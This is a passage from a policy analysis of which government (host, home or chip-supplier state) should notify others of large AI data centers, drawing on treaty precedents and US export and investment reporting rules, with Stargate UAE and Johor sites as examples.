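There are a few awkward exceptions. Two governments may claim the same land, and each may object if the other reports a site there. If Beijing and Taipei both joined an agreement, each could claim the right to report on data centers in Taiwan. A data center on a ship at sea or a satellite in orbit has no host state, so drafters would have to use the state of registration instead.

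A cluster can also cross a border. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if fast links connect them or if they work together on the same task, even in different buildings. A company could link servers in Singapore with servers in nearby Johor, Malaysia. The cluster would then have two host states, and each might find that its part is too small to require notice. A treaty could fix this by applying the size threshold to the whole cluster and making each host report its part.

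### How treaties assign the duty by place

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the most useful model because it covers private factories as well as government stockpiles. It bans chemical weapons and provides for monitoring of the lawful industry that could help make them. Article VI requires each party to submit an initial declaration and then annual ones about relevant chemicals and plants. The duty covers facilities on a party's territory "or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control".

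Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host state declares a relevant plant, whoever owns it. If a German company runs one in India, India declares it. For plants that handle chemicals on the convention's second list, the declaration must give the exact address and the name of the owner or operating company, but it need not state the owner's nationality.

"Jurisdiction or control" extends the duty beyond a party's borders. Jurisdiction covers a ship that flies the state's flag, for example. Control covers foreign land that the state's army occupies, so an occupying state cannot avoid reporting what is there by pointing out that it has no legal title to the land.

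This phrase refers to a state's control of a place, whereas the seabed rules concern an investor's control of a company. OpenAI may control what a cluster in Abu Dhabi computes, but that does not put the building under the control of the United States, so under the convention's wording the UAE would report it.

Article VII requires each party to enact criminal laws against the activities the convention bans, and to extend those laws to its own nationals anywhere in the world. The extension is mandatory only for natural persons, meaning individuals, so a party does not have to apply its criminal law to a company's conduct abroad. It also concerns banned activities and requires no reports about lawful plants. The drafters thus based reporting on territory and used nationality to extend criminal law abroad. A data center treaty could do the same by having the host report and the home state prosecute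 citizens who help to conceal a site.

The analogy has a weakness, because a chemical plant makes its product on site, where inspectors can take samples. A customer on another continent can use a data center over the internet and leave nothing at the site that an outsider could recognise. There was therefore less reason for the convention to cover foreign users.

Most of the convention's declarations concern existing plants, but some give advance notice, and the host state files these too. A party that plans to open a new small-scale facility for the most dangerous listed chemicals must describe it at least 180 days before operations begin. For chemicals on the second list, parties also report the production they expect in the coming year.

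The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm address planned projects more directly. They apply to lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another country through their physical consequences. The duty to notify falls on the "State of origin", which is the state that has the planned or existing activity in its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. If an assessment finds such a risk, that state must send the assessment to the states likely to be affected. It must then wait up to six months for their response before deciding whether to authorise the project. It may withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, but must share as much as it can.

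The Commission's commentary treats territory as the dominant criterion for jurisdiction and as conclusive evidence of it, so the territorial state prevails where jurisdictions compete. The exception is where international law obliges a state to yield jurisdiction on its own territory. For example, when a foreign ship is on innocent passage (a peaceful voyage through coastal waters), the state whose flag it flies must take the preventive measures. Under the commentary, if several states have jurisdiction over an activity at the same time, each must comply, jointly where appropriate.

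The most natural way to reconcile these passages is to say that the territorial state always owes the duty, and that another state with jurisdiction over the same activity may owe it as well. The UAE would then be a state of origin for Stargate UAE regardless of the United States' status. The United States would be one too only if its authority over OpenAI amounts to jurisdiction over the activity in Abu Dhabi, and the commentary is not meant to settle every dispute of that kind.

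The articles create no duty to announce AI data centers. They are not a treaty, and they cover only physical consequences, which excludes most of the harm governments fear from AI, such as a cyberattack by a model trained at the site. Pollution from the site's power station could be covered. The articles are useful as a drafting model because they mention planned activities and the territorial state in the same sentence.

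### Article V of the draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, applies a rule of this kind to AI chips. It aims to stop companies and governments from building AI far more capable than humans, partly by bringing nearly all large groups of chips under monitoring. Under Article V, each party ensures that all "covered chip clusters" within its jurisdiction are in facilities it has declared to a new international technical body. A covered cluster has more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The first phase of Stargate UAE would be almost 16,000 times that threshold.

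Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party must find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register lists location, chip type, quantity, serial numbers where available and the connections between chips. Each party must then update it at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, whether within the country or across a border. The technical body must approve the move.

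Article V doesn't make clear which state is responsible for foreign-owned sites, because the draft never defines "jurisdiction". The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the word to places, but Article V applies it to chip clusters, and Article IV, on training, refers to "any entity within its jurisdiction", which could include a company's operations abroad. The United States could therefore read Article V as covering OpenAI's cluster in Abu Dhabi, or as leaving it to the UAE. References to "domestic" consolidation and to help from domestic authorities favour the second, territorial reading. Adding "on its territory, whoever owns them" would remove the ambiguity.

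The register also has no entry for owner, operator or tenant. For the Johor site where Speedmatrix allegedly ran chips for Alibaba, it would have listed the address and the serial numbers but neither company. This omission matters less under the draft, because inspectors would monitor what the chips were doing. A treaty that required only notices would have no inspectors to make up for the missing names.

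The larger omission is planned sites, because Article V doesn't require anyone to report a building before it holds chips. For a new campus, the earliest warning would be the notice of the first chip transfer, given 14 days ahead. By then the developer would have signed the contracts, built the halls and connected the power. For Stargate UAE, a duty triggered by the planning application could have given other governments many more months of warning. The draft itself lists a precedent for advance notice, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties agreed to tell each other when they replaced their largest warships.

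### How much control territory gives

Critics of the host rule can argue that a state does not necessarily control the data centers on its soil. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, using 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. They searched 193 countries with an AI search tool, found projects in 123, and checked every entry by hand against news articles, government announcements and industry reports. They then recorded the nationality of each operator, meaning the company that ran the site or provided cloud services from it. Their data ends in the third quarter of 2024.

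Few figures for computing power were public, so the researchers weighted projects by investment, which came to $360 billion in total.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% |
| From the host country, other than China | 10% | 11% |
| From another country | 12% | Negligible |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

For projects reported to involve AI, the American share of investment was 56 per cent. Richardson and colleagues conclude that foreign companies operated about 53 per cent of data centers, measured by investment value. That figure is slightly too high because their Chinese figure includes Chinese firms' data centers inside China. The unidentified operators matter more, because if all of them were local, host-country firms would operate nearly half of the data centers by value.

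The researchers also estimate how far American authority could reach. They start with another firm's estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, then add 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, for a total of 76 per cent. They call this a rough first estimate, and it assumes that a dollar of investment buys the same capacity everywhere. The total measures possible legal claims, which they stress do not guarantee control.

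Other research warns against inferring control from location. In a 2024 census of GPUs in public clouds, Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries by the GPUs located in their territory. The "Compute North" has enough chips to develop AI, the "Compute South" can mostly only run it, and the "Compute Desert" has almost no chips. Richardson and colleagues object that the census ignores grounds for jurisdiction other than territory. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes a related point in its review of earlier studies, which is that a state's real autonomy also depends on who owns the equipment and who supplies it.

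These findings weaken the case for the host rule less than they seem to, because a state can notify other states of a data center without controlling what it computes, as long as it has the information. Malaysia could report a Microsoft campus in Johor accurately even if it had no say over what Microsoft ran there. Foreign operation weakens the host's report mainly on chips and users, because the company may share those details more readily with its own government than with the host.

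### Data embassies

The hardest case for the host rule is a site where the host has agreed to give up some of its jurisdiction, such as a data embassy, which is a data center in one country that operates under the law of another. Estonia, for example, keeps backup copies of state registers in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission.

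Saudi Arabia has proposed to offer such arrangements on a larger scale. Its Communications, Space and Technology Commission published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025, with three models:

- In a private hub, a foreign government uses a data center for its own purposes under its own law.
- In an extended hub, a company operates the site under the foreign state's law.
- In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia holds its customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government has designated.

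EnterpriseAM reported that a guest country would have 120 days to retrieve its data if its agreement ended. The 1961 Vienna Convention protects ordinary embassies but may not cover data centers, so each hub would need its own bilateral agreement. The Saudi law was still a draft in May 2025, when American officials worried that chips sold to Saudi Arabia might benefit China. It is unclear whether the kingdom has enacted it since.

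Suppose Saudi Arabia and the United States agree to place a 100 MW hub near Riyadh under American law, and an American cloud company runs it. The site is still on Saudi territory, and Saudi officials still approve the land and the grid connection. But they may have promised not to enter the building, so inspectors would need Saudi permission to reach the site and American permission to enter the building. Under a duty limited to clusters "within their jurisdiction", each government could claim that the hub belonged in the other's report.

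The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem. A party must report chemical weapons on its territory even if another state owns them and they are in a place under that other state's jurisdiction or control. When inspectors visit one party's facility on another party's territory, the party whose facility it is has the main duties, and the host must help the inspectors reach it.

The Commission's example of the foreign ship, which suggests that only the guest state should give notice, fits a data center poorly. A ship on innocent passage soon leaves, but a hub would draw power from the Saudi grid for years.

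A workable rule would make the host report every site on its territory, whatever law applies inside. Saudi Arabia would report the hub's location, power, date and the name of the guest state, which it needs to know anyway to connect the hub. The United States would report the chips, operator and tenants. Saudi Arabia could write this division into the hub agreement, since it has no obligation to admit foreign law. The rule would not expose a store of government records like Estonia's, which would be far too small to reach a threshold meant for AI campuses.

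## The case for making the home state notify

In the Saudi hub example, the United States would report the chips, operator and tenants because an American company would know those details. Supporters of a home-state duty can argue that the home state should report the whole project. A parent company plans and finances a foreign site before any official there issues a permit. Few states are home to frontier firms, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Those states can order their companies to report, and the order still applies when a company takes its next project to a different host. If this is right, a few governments could report most of the world's large foreign-run sites without waiting for new laws in each of the 123 countries where Richardson and colleagues found data center projects.

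### Who knows about a project first

When a company builds a data center abroad for its own use, the parent company usually knows of the plan before the host government does. If an American cloud company wants its own campus in Johor, its directors in the United States have to approve the spending before a local subsidiary applies for land or power. The American government could therefore learn of the plan before Malaysia's planning officers do.

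The American government probably had no such head start with Stargate UAE. G42 builds and pays for the site, and the UAE's national security adviser controls G42, so officials in Abu Dhabi had at least as much opportunity to know about it.

The premise fails when a local developer builds first and looks for customers later. If a Malaysian developer got permission for a 100 MW building in January 2027 and an American AI company signed a lease in January 2028, Malaysia could give notice many months before the United States had anything to report. Tenants do change or commit late. Bridge Data Centres gave Zenlayer the capacity it had set aside for Megaspeed, and Nebius had only a preliminary deal for its space at the Saudi campus.

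Supporters can reply that an empty building is not yet an AI data center, and that the tenant will decide what to compute there. The tenant's home state could give notice when the tenant reserves the space, normally before the chips arrive. This works only if the duty to notify covers leases and reservations as well as purchases. Even then, other governments would learn of the building later than if the host gave notice.

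### How few home states there are

Investment figures from Richardson and colleagues support the claim that few home states matter. Outside the United States, American and Chinese firms ran about 83 per cent of the data center investment whose operator was known. Firms from the host country ran nearly all the rest, and for them the host and home state are the same. The United States and China could therefore report almost all the foreign-run investment with a known operator.

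The number of companies is small too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed a reporting rule for large AI models and clusters in the Federal Register (2024). It estimated that zero to 15 American companies exceeded the rule's thresholds at the time, and expected the number to grow.

But companies other than frontier firms also build or rent large sites abroad. Nebius is based in Amsterdam and Megaspeed in Singapore, so a treaty that bound only the United States and China would cover neither.

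Concentration also makes the home rule fragile. If the United States stayed out, a treaty that relied on home states alone would lose coverage of about three quarters of the investment with a known operator. Under a host rule, the treaty would lose only the sites on American soil. Those sites hold a large share of the world's computing power, but the UAE and Malaysia would still have to report American companies' campuses on their territory.

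### What a government can order a company to report

The American government has already compelled AI companies to report. The Defense Production Act, a law meant to keep American industry ready to support national defence, authorises the president to require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. In January 2024 BIS used it to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful AI models, which it could do without agents in another country.

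However, a parent company can report only what it knows or has a right to find out. OpenAI could tell Washington how much capacity it plans to run in Abu Dhabi. But if G42 buys the chips, it holds the purchase contracts, and OpenAI may not know how many chips the rest of the site contains. A home state's report would therefore be most useful on the entries where the host's officials know least, such as the operator and the tenants, and would add little on land or power.

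Other home states would need a comparable law. A treaty could require each party to enact one, but until then a government might have only voluntary answers to report.

### Following a company from one host to the next

If a company moved its planned campus from Johor to Indonesia, Malaysia would have nothing to report. The company's home state would still have to report the campus, even if Indonesia had not joined the treaty.

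The home state can also add up a company's sites. Suppose a treaty applied to clusters of more than 100,000 H100s, and a company rented 40,000 in each of three countries. No host would have to report unless the treaty counted the sites together. The company's home state could ask for the total and learn that it was 120,000.

The wording of a duty determines whether it follows the company abroad. Existing government rules that reach activities abroad differ on whether the state has to be involved, whether subsidiaries count, and whether the report comes before or after the event.

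### The nuclear rule and state involvement

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors civilian nuclear work under agreements with individual states. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept checks on nuclear material in their peaceful activities (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The checks cover activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or "carried out under its control anywhere".

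Those checks focused on declared nuclear material, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found that Iraq had hidden much of its programme. States then negotiated the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access. Article 2 lists what a state must report and Article 3 sets out when, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004).

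Article 2.a(i) covers research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material. A state must describe such research and give its location if the state funds, specifically authorises or controls it, or if someone does it on the state's behalf. The rule applies to research "carried out anywhere", including abroad. If Japan paid for such research on enrichment at a laboratory in Australia, Japan would have to declare it. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, and the state must update it every year. Another part of Article 2 requires the state to declare its general plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

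Article 2.b(i) of the protocol covers private research without those links to the state, but only on sensitive subjects such as enrichment and reprocessing, and only inside the state's own territory. The state must make "every reasonable effort" to supply the information. The protocol therefore doesn't require states to report privately funded research that their companies do abroad, which is the closest nuclear equivalent of OpenAI's work in Abu Dhabi. Supporters of a home-state duty can cite the protocol as precedent for a duty that reaches "anywhere", but not for applying that duty to private firms.

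It would also be unfair to require notice of AI data centers only when a state funds or authorises them. It is reasonable to make governments report what they pay for or approve, but if a data center treaty stopped there, countries with state-backed AI companies would report far more than countries with private ones. The UAE would probably have to report a campus that G42 built in France, since a senior UAE official controls the company, while the United States might not have to report a larger campus that Microsoft built next door.

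Export licences could count as authorisation, which would bring some private projects under the treaty. But the American chip rule of November 2026 exempts recipients headquartered in the United States from needing a licence in Malaysia and four other countries, though they must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American company in Johor could then avoid the treaty because its own government trusted it enough not to require a licence. State involvement could be one trigger for a home state's duty to notify, but a treaty also needs a trigger that applies to companies whether or not the state is involved.

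### The Antarctic rule and private expeditions

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has a trigger of that kind. Under Article VII(5), printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1961), each party must give the others advance notice of all expeditions by its ships or nationals and all expeditions "organized in or proceeding from its territory". It must also give notice of stations that its nationals occupy and of military personnel or equipment that it plans to bring in, and all these duties apply regardless of who pays.

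*The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, signed in 1991, includes tourism and other non-governmental activities among those that require notice under Article VII(5) of the treaty. An American government filing, reproduced in OMB.report's *Legal Authorities*, cites the article as the legal basis for collecting information.

The words "organized in" would be useful for data centers because the United States would have to give notice if a company registered in the Cayman Islands organized its campus from an office in San Francisco. The wording also allows countries' duties to overlap. If a German company chartered a Norwegian ship and sailed from Argentina, all three countries would have to report the voyage.

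The Antarctic precedent only partly supports home-state notice, because Antarctica has no host state in the ordinary sense. Seven countries claim parts of it, and the treaty sets those claims aside without settling them. No government could have reported expeditions as the accepted host, so the drafters had to rely on nationality and the place of departure. Their rule shows that states can give advance notice of private activities abroad, but not that home states do this better than hosts.

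### The American proposal for large clusters

The rule that BIS proposed on 11 September 2024 came closest to a home-state duty for AI data centers. It would have carried out part of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required the Commerce Department to obtain reports on large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power.

The proposal applied to "covered U.S. persons", a term that included American citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, together with their foreign branches. They would have had to report if they did either of the following, or planned to within six months:

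- trained an AI model with more than 10^26 computational operations;
- acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

The proposal did not specify which number format to use when measuring peak performance. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster threshold equals about 100,000 H100s. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which lowers the threshold to about 50,000. The first phase of Stargate UAE, at about 253,000 H100-equivalents, would exceed either figure.

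Companies would have notified BIS by email every quarter. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have covered everything planned until 15 October. BIS would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, plus 14 days to correct an incomplete reply. The proposal required those questions to cover the training, ownership, security and test results of models. It did not require any about the location or size of a cluster, although the executive order required both and BIS could have added them.

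Six months is a short look-ahead for a construction project. Suppose the proposal had been in force and OpenAI had taken possession of the Abu Dhabi cluster on 1 December 2026, Epoch AI's projected start date. The first notice to include the cluster would have been due on 15 July 2026, almost 14 months after the partners announced the project. A broad reading of "developing" could have brought that date forward to the start of construction, but the proposal did not define the word.

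The proposal covered clusters abroad because it applied according to who possessed a cluster, not where it was located. It named foreign branches, which are legally part of the company, but not subsidiaries, which are separate companies. This suggests that subsidiaries were outside the proposal, according to Mondaq's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements For Advanced AI Models And Computing Clusters* (2024). If so, OpenAI could have avoided reporting the cluster by having a UAE subsidiary take possession of it, unless BIS had treated OpenAI as the cluster's developer.

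The other gap concerned rented computing power. If G42 owns the chips and OpenAI rents their computing power, OpenAI could have argued that it had not acquired or come into possession of a cluster. The training threshold would have covered some of these cases, since the first phase could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at 40 per cent of its peak speed. But the threshold would not have applied to use of the site only to answer customers' requests.

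President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, as the law firm Wiley reported in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that many rules the order had called for stayed in place until agencies could rescind them. The cluster rule, however, was only a proposal and had never taken effect. In February 2026, a tracking page for the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), still listed no final version. BIS appears to have let the proposal lapse without formally withdrawing it.

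BIS had expected the reports to take about 5,000 hours a year across all companies. If 15 companies had shared that work equally, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The proposal is weak evidence that a home-state duty can survive a change of government, but it suggests that companies could manage the paperwork.

### Outbound investment notices

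Another American rule already requires companies to report some of their business abroad. The Outbound Investment Security Program covers American investments in certain semiconductor, quantum and AI businesses linked to "countries of concern", in practice China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It bans the most sensitive deals and requires investors to notify the US Treasury of others.

The program took effect on 2 January 2025 under an executive order. Congress gave it a statutory basis in the COINS Act, which the president signed on 18 December 2025. According to JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions*, the Treasury has 450 days to issue new regulations, or until about mid-March 2027. Until it does, companies must follow the existing rule (HSF Kramer, *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program*, 2026).

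An investor has to notify the Treasury no later than 30 days after completing a deal, or 30 days after discovering that the deal was notifiable if it learns this only later. A company can therefore comply by giving notice after the money has moved, which is closer to a declaration than to advance notice. A data center treaty would have to set the deadline before construction or before the lease.

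The program handles subsidiaries better than the BIS proposal did. An American parent must report a notifiable deal by a foreign company it controls, so it cannot avoid the duty by using a local subsidiary. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* explains that the new act also applies to an American who knowingly directs a foreign company's notifiable deal. The act still covers some greenfield projects, which are new operations built from scratch.

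The program, however, does not cover every host country, because its scope depends on a list of countries of concern. The new regulations are to lengthen that list, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime* (2026), but they will not make the duty to notify worldwide. An ordinary American investment in a UAE campus needs no notice. The act adds supercomputing to the notifiable technologies, but Skadden expects the first changes to have little practical effect (*US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, 2026).

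Congress also expected some investors not to report their deals. The Treasury must set up a process to find deals that investors failed to report, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). A home state would need a similar process for data centers, such as comparing company reports with press coverage and satellite images.

| Rule | Does it cover a foreign subsidiary? | When is the report due? | Who receives it? |
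|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol, Article 2.a(i) | Only if the state funds, specifically authorises or controls the research, or it is done on the state's behalf | Within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, then yearly | IAEA |
| Antarctic Treaty, Article VII(5) | Yes, if the parent organises the expedition from the state's territory | In advance, with no fixed period | All other parties |
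| US cluster proposal of 2024 | Apparently not | Quarterly, looking six months ahead | US Commerce Department |
| US outbound investment rule | Yes, if an American parent controls it | Within 30 days after the deal | US Treasury |

Drafters could combine the useful parts by requiring a home state to report any large cluster that its companies, or foreign companies they control, plan to build, buy or rent anywhere in the world. The report would go to the other parties before the company made a binding commitment.

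### Objections from hosts and companies

Host governments may see a home-state duty as foreign regulation of their territory. The home state has a good legal answer in the *Lotus* judgment, because the United States could order OpenAI's head office in San Francisco to report without sending any official into Abu Dhabi. The complaint would be more serious if Washington used the reports to block projects, or ordered staff in the UAE to collect information that UAE law protects. The home state could reduce objections by sending the host a copy of each notice before circulating it, so that the host could also correct mistakes.

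Secrecy laws create a harder conflict, because a company may be unable to obey both governments. France has had a "blocking statute" since 1968 that restricts the transfer of business information for use in foreign legal proceedings. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that the statute did not stop American courts from ordering French companies to produce evidence, though it told judges to weigh both countries' interests. A company that obeyed such an order could still face a penalty in France. China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement.

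Those laws mainly concern courts and investigations, and may not apply to a routine report about a building. A host could still pass a law that made the size and location of AI sites a state secret. If the host had joined the treaty, it could agree to exempt the entries in a notice from that law. Otherwise the home state could ask only for records at the parent's head office, and accept a notice that named the host and stated which details the company had withheld. Early timing also helps, because a company can make permission to report a condition of the deal before it signs, but has much less bargaining power once construction has started.

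Governments and companies also worry about how recipients will use a notice. A second report puts a site's details in another government's files, where spies or hackers could find them. The home state could omit the exact coordinates and let the host give them to a smaller group. That would reduce the risk of an attack but not of sanctions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that Chinese supercomputer announcements often led to American sanctions in the late 2010s and early 2020s. The sanctions probably caused China to publish less, and in 2022 it stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers.

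China would have a similar reason to keep quiet about its companies' data centers abroad, since American investigators would learn where to look from a notice about a Chinese tenant in Johor. A treaty could forbid parties to impose sanctions based on a notice, but a government could claim it had learned of the site another way. This objection has no complete answer, so a home state's reports may be least reliable for the companies that other governments most want to know about. Those governments would need the host's reports as well.

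A company could also move its headquarters to a state outside the treaty. It is unlikely to do so just to avoid a few hundred hours of paperwork, though it might if notices regularly led to sanctions or delays. A control test would still cover the company if the real decisions stayed in the old country, and a rule about people who direct foreign deals would cover executives who remained citizens of that country. The BIS proposal would have required a company that had reported once to confirm for seven further quarters that it had nothing new to report. Treaty drafters could adapt this idea by requiring companies to keep reporting to their former home state for two years after they leave, though that state could enforce the duty only against people or assets still within its reach.

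The last objection is that a company's report may never leave its own government. Under the BIS proposal, the Defense Production Act would have barred officials from disclosing the reports unless the president found that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. India or France would have learned nothing from an American company's filing. A treaty would have to require the home state to pass the information on, and each party would have to change any confidentiality law that prevented this. Companies could file a short notice for foreign governments and a longer confidential report for their own, so officials would not have to decide line by line what they could share.

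## Reports from the state that supplies the chips

A government can also demand reports about a foreign data center because of the chips inside it. American export law applies to Nvidia's advanced chips wherever they go. If a Taiwanese manufacturer sells Nvidia servers to a Malaysian company for a building in Johor, the United States is only the supplier state, neither host nor home, but it may still require the seller to get permission.

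Much of this authority rests on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. A chip covered by the rule stays covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The United States has no police in Johor to enforce the rule, but it can restrict a buyer's future supply, as it did when it blacklisted Megaspeed.

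The United States is often both the home state and the supplier state, so the two roles are easy to confuse. The table lists them separately for four possible projects in Johor, all with Malaysia as the host state.

| Project in Johor | Home state | Supplier state |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company with Nvidia chips | United States | United States |
| Chinese company with Nvidia chips | China | United States |
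| Malaysian company with Nvidia chips | Malaysia | United States |
| American company with Huawei chips | United States | China |

If an American company installs Nvidia chips, Washington can ask for a report based on its authority over either the company or the chips. If a Chinese company installs them, Washington can rely only on its authority over the chips. An American company is unlikely to choose Huawei, partly because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could itself break American export rules. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably made them with American technology. Washington therefore claims some authority even over Chinese chips, but it doesn't receive shipping reports from Huawei.

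### Licences for five countries

The newest American rule on chip exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. The text uses "Super Intelligence" to mean "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order changed the official term.

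Anyone who ships advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transfers them within those countries, now needs a licence. BIS chose these five countries because it sees a high risk of diversion there. It decides each application on its merits, considering how effective the country's export controls are and how well its officials cooperate with American enforcement. The commerce secretary can add more countries.

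The exporter doesn't need a licence if the final recipient or end user is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent there, but it must send BIS a monthly report under section 743.10 of the export regulations. For a delivery to Microsoft in Johor, the exporter would usually be Nvidia or a server manufacturer, and Microsoft would have nothing to file.

The report is due by the first business day of the following month, so the deadline for chips shipped on 3 December 2026 is 4 January 2027. The table compares the report's contents, as National Law Review lists them, with the six entries of a minimal advance notice.

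| Entry in a minimal notice | What the monthly report contains |
|---|---|
| Place | The ultimate destination |
| Power | Nothing |
| Chips | Product name and product code, export classification, TPP and quantity |
| Owner | The parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents |
| Operator | Any additional end users |
| Date | The date of the transaction |

The report is most useful for the number of chips, which is missing from the public record on Stargate UAE. It also names the ultimate parent companies, which would save other governments some work in identifying a home state. But "ultimate destination" could mean a street address or only a country. The report also covers only what the exporter has shipped. If a company planned a campus of 100,000 chips and received 5,000 in the first month, the report would show 5,000.

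### The limit on serving Chinese companies

Another part of the rule, section 744.24, applies worldwide. It requires a licence if the exporter knows the chips are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

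TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, that is 990 × 16 = 15,840. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,840 gives about 757.6, so the 758th H100 crosses it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) starts from a slightly lower figure, 15,832, and also gets 758. Four racks of the newer GB300 systems planned for Stargate UAE, at 72 chips per rack, would be enough to cross the threshold.

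The threshold of 758 H100-equivalents is very small beside a large campus. At the density Epoch AI expects in Abu Dhabi, that many would need about 0.6 MW, and the first 200 MW there would contain more than 330 times as many. But the threshold counts only the computing power that restricted companies can use, whatever the size of the site. A Norwegian data center with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without crossing the threshold, but not 800. If all its customers were European, Washington would receive no information about it under this section.

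Splitting the chips between buildings does not necessarily avoid the limit, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as sites whose physical or digital networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Suppose a Chinese company rents 300 H100s in each of Johor, Jakarta and Osaka. Each group has 4.75 million TPP, well under the limit. But if the operator runs the three groups as one pool, BIS counts their combined 14.26 million TPP and the seller needs a licence.

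According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule doesn't make clear whether operators must add together the computing power that unrelated Chinese companies rent at one site. If two such companies each rented 500 H100s, each would have 7.92 million TPP, and together they would have 15.84 million. A treaty with a size threshold would need to settle this question before anyone could work out whether a notice was due.

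The rule also covers indirect customers. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a company in Singapore that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company can bring the data center over the limit. To show that it did not know of such a customer, an exporter must collect information about how the data center screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center refuses to provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

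This could produce the information about tenants and users that Malaysia's trade ministry lacked. But exporters only have to be able to provide the screening information, so much of it may stay in their files until BIS asks for it.

The duty continues after delivery. If a data center later rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, BIS treats this as a new transfer, even though no chip has moved. The owner or operator must get a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale. Data centers that were already serving such customers on a large scale before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

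An exemption covers computing power that companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or content for users. The exemption matters in Johor because ByteDance has a large presence there. Chips used only to recommend TikTok videos could qualify if the exporter files the required information, but chips used to run a chatbot could not.

BIS also claims that part of this restriction is old, because a 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" based in China already covered data centers where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advises companies that broke that rule to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier arrangements contestable.

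The companies have a reasonable complaint. In a 2009 opinion, BIS said that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it repeated that position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The dispute shows a risk of relying on a supplier's national law for notice, because one government can change what companies must report without asking any host.

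### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE is not among the five countries and falls under a separate final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which took effect on 10 July 2026. The rule moved the UAE into a group of countries that receive favourable treatment under American export law, but kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips unless the final recipient and all end users are on an approved list.

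Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) describes who is on the list:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries;
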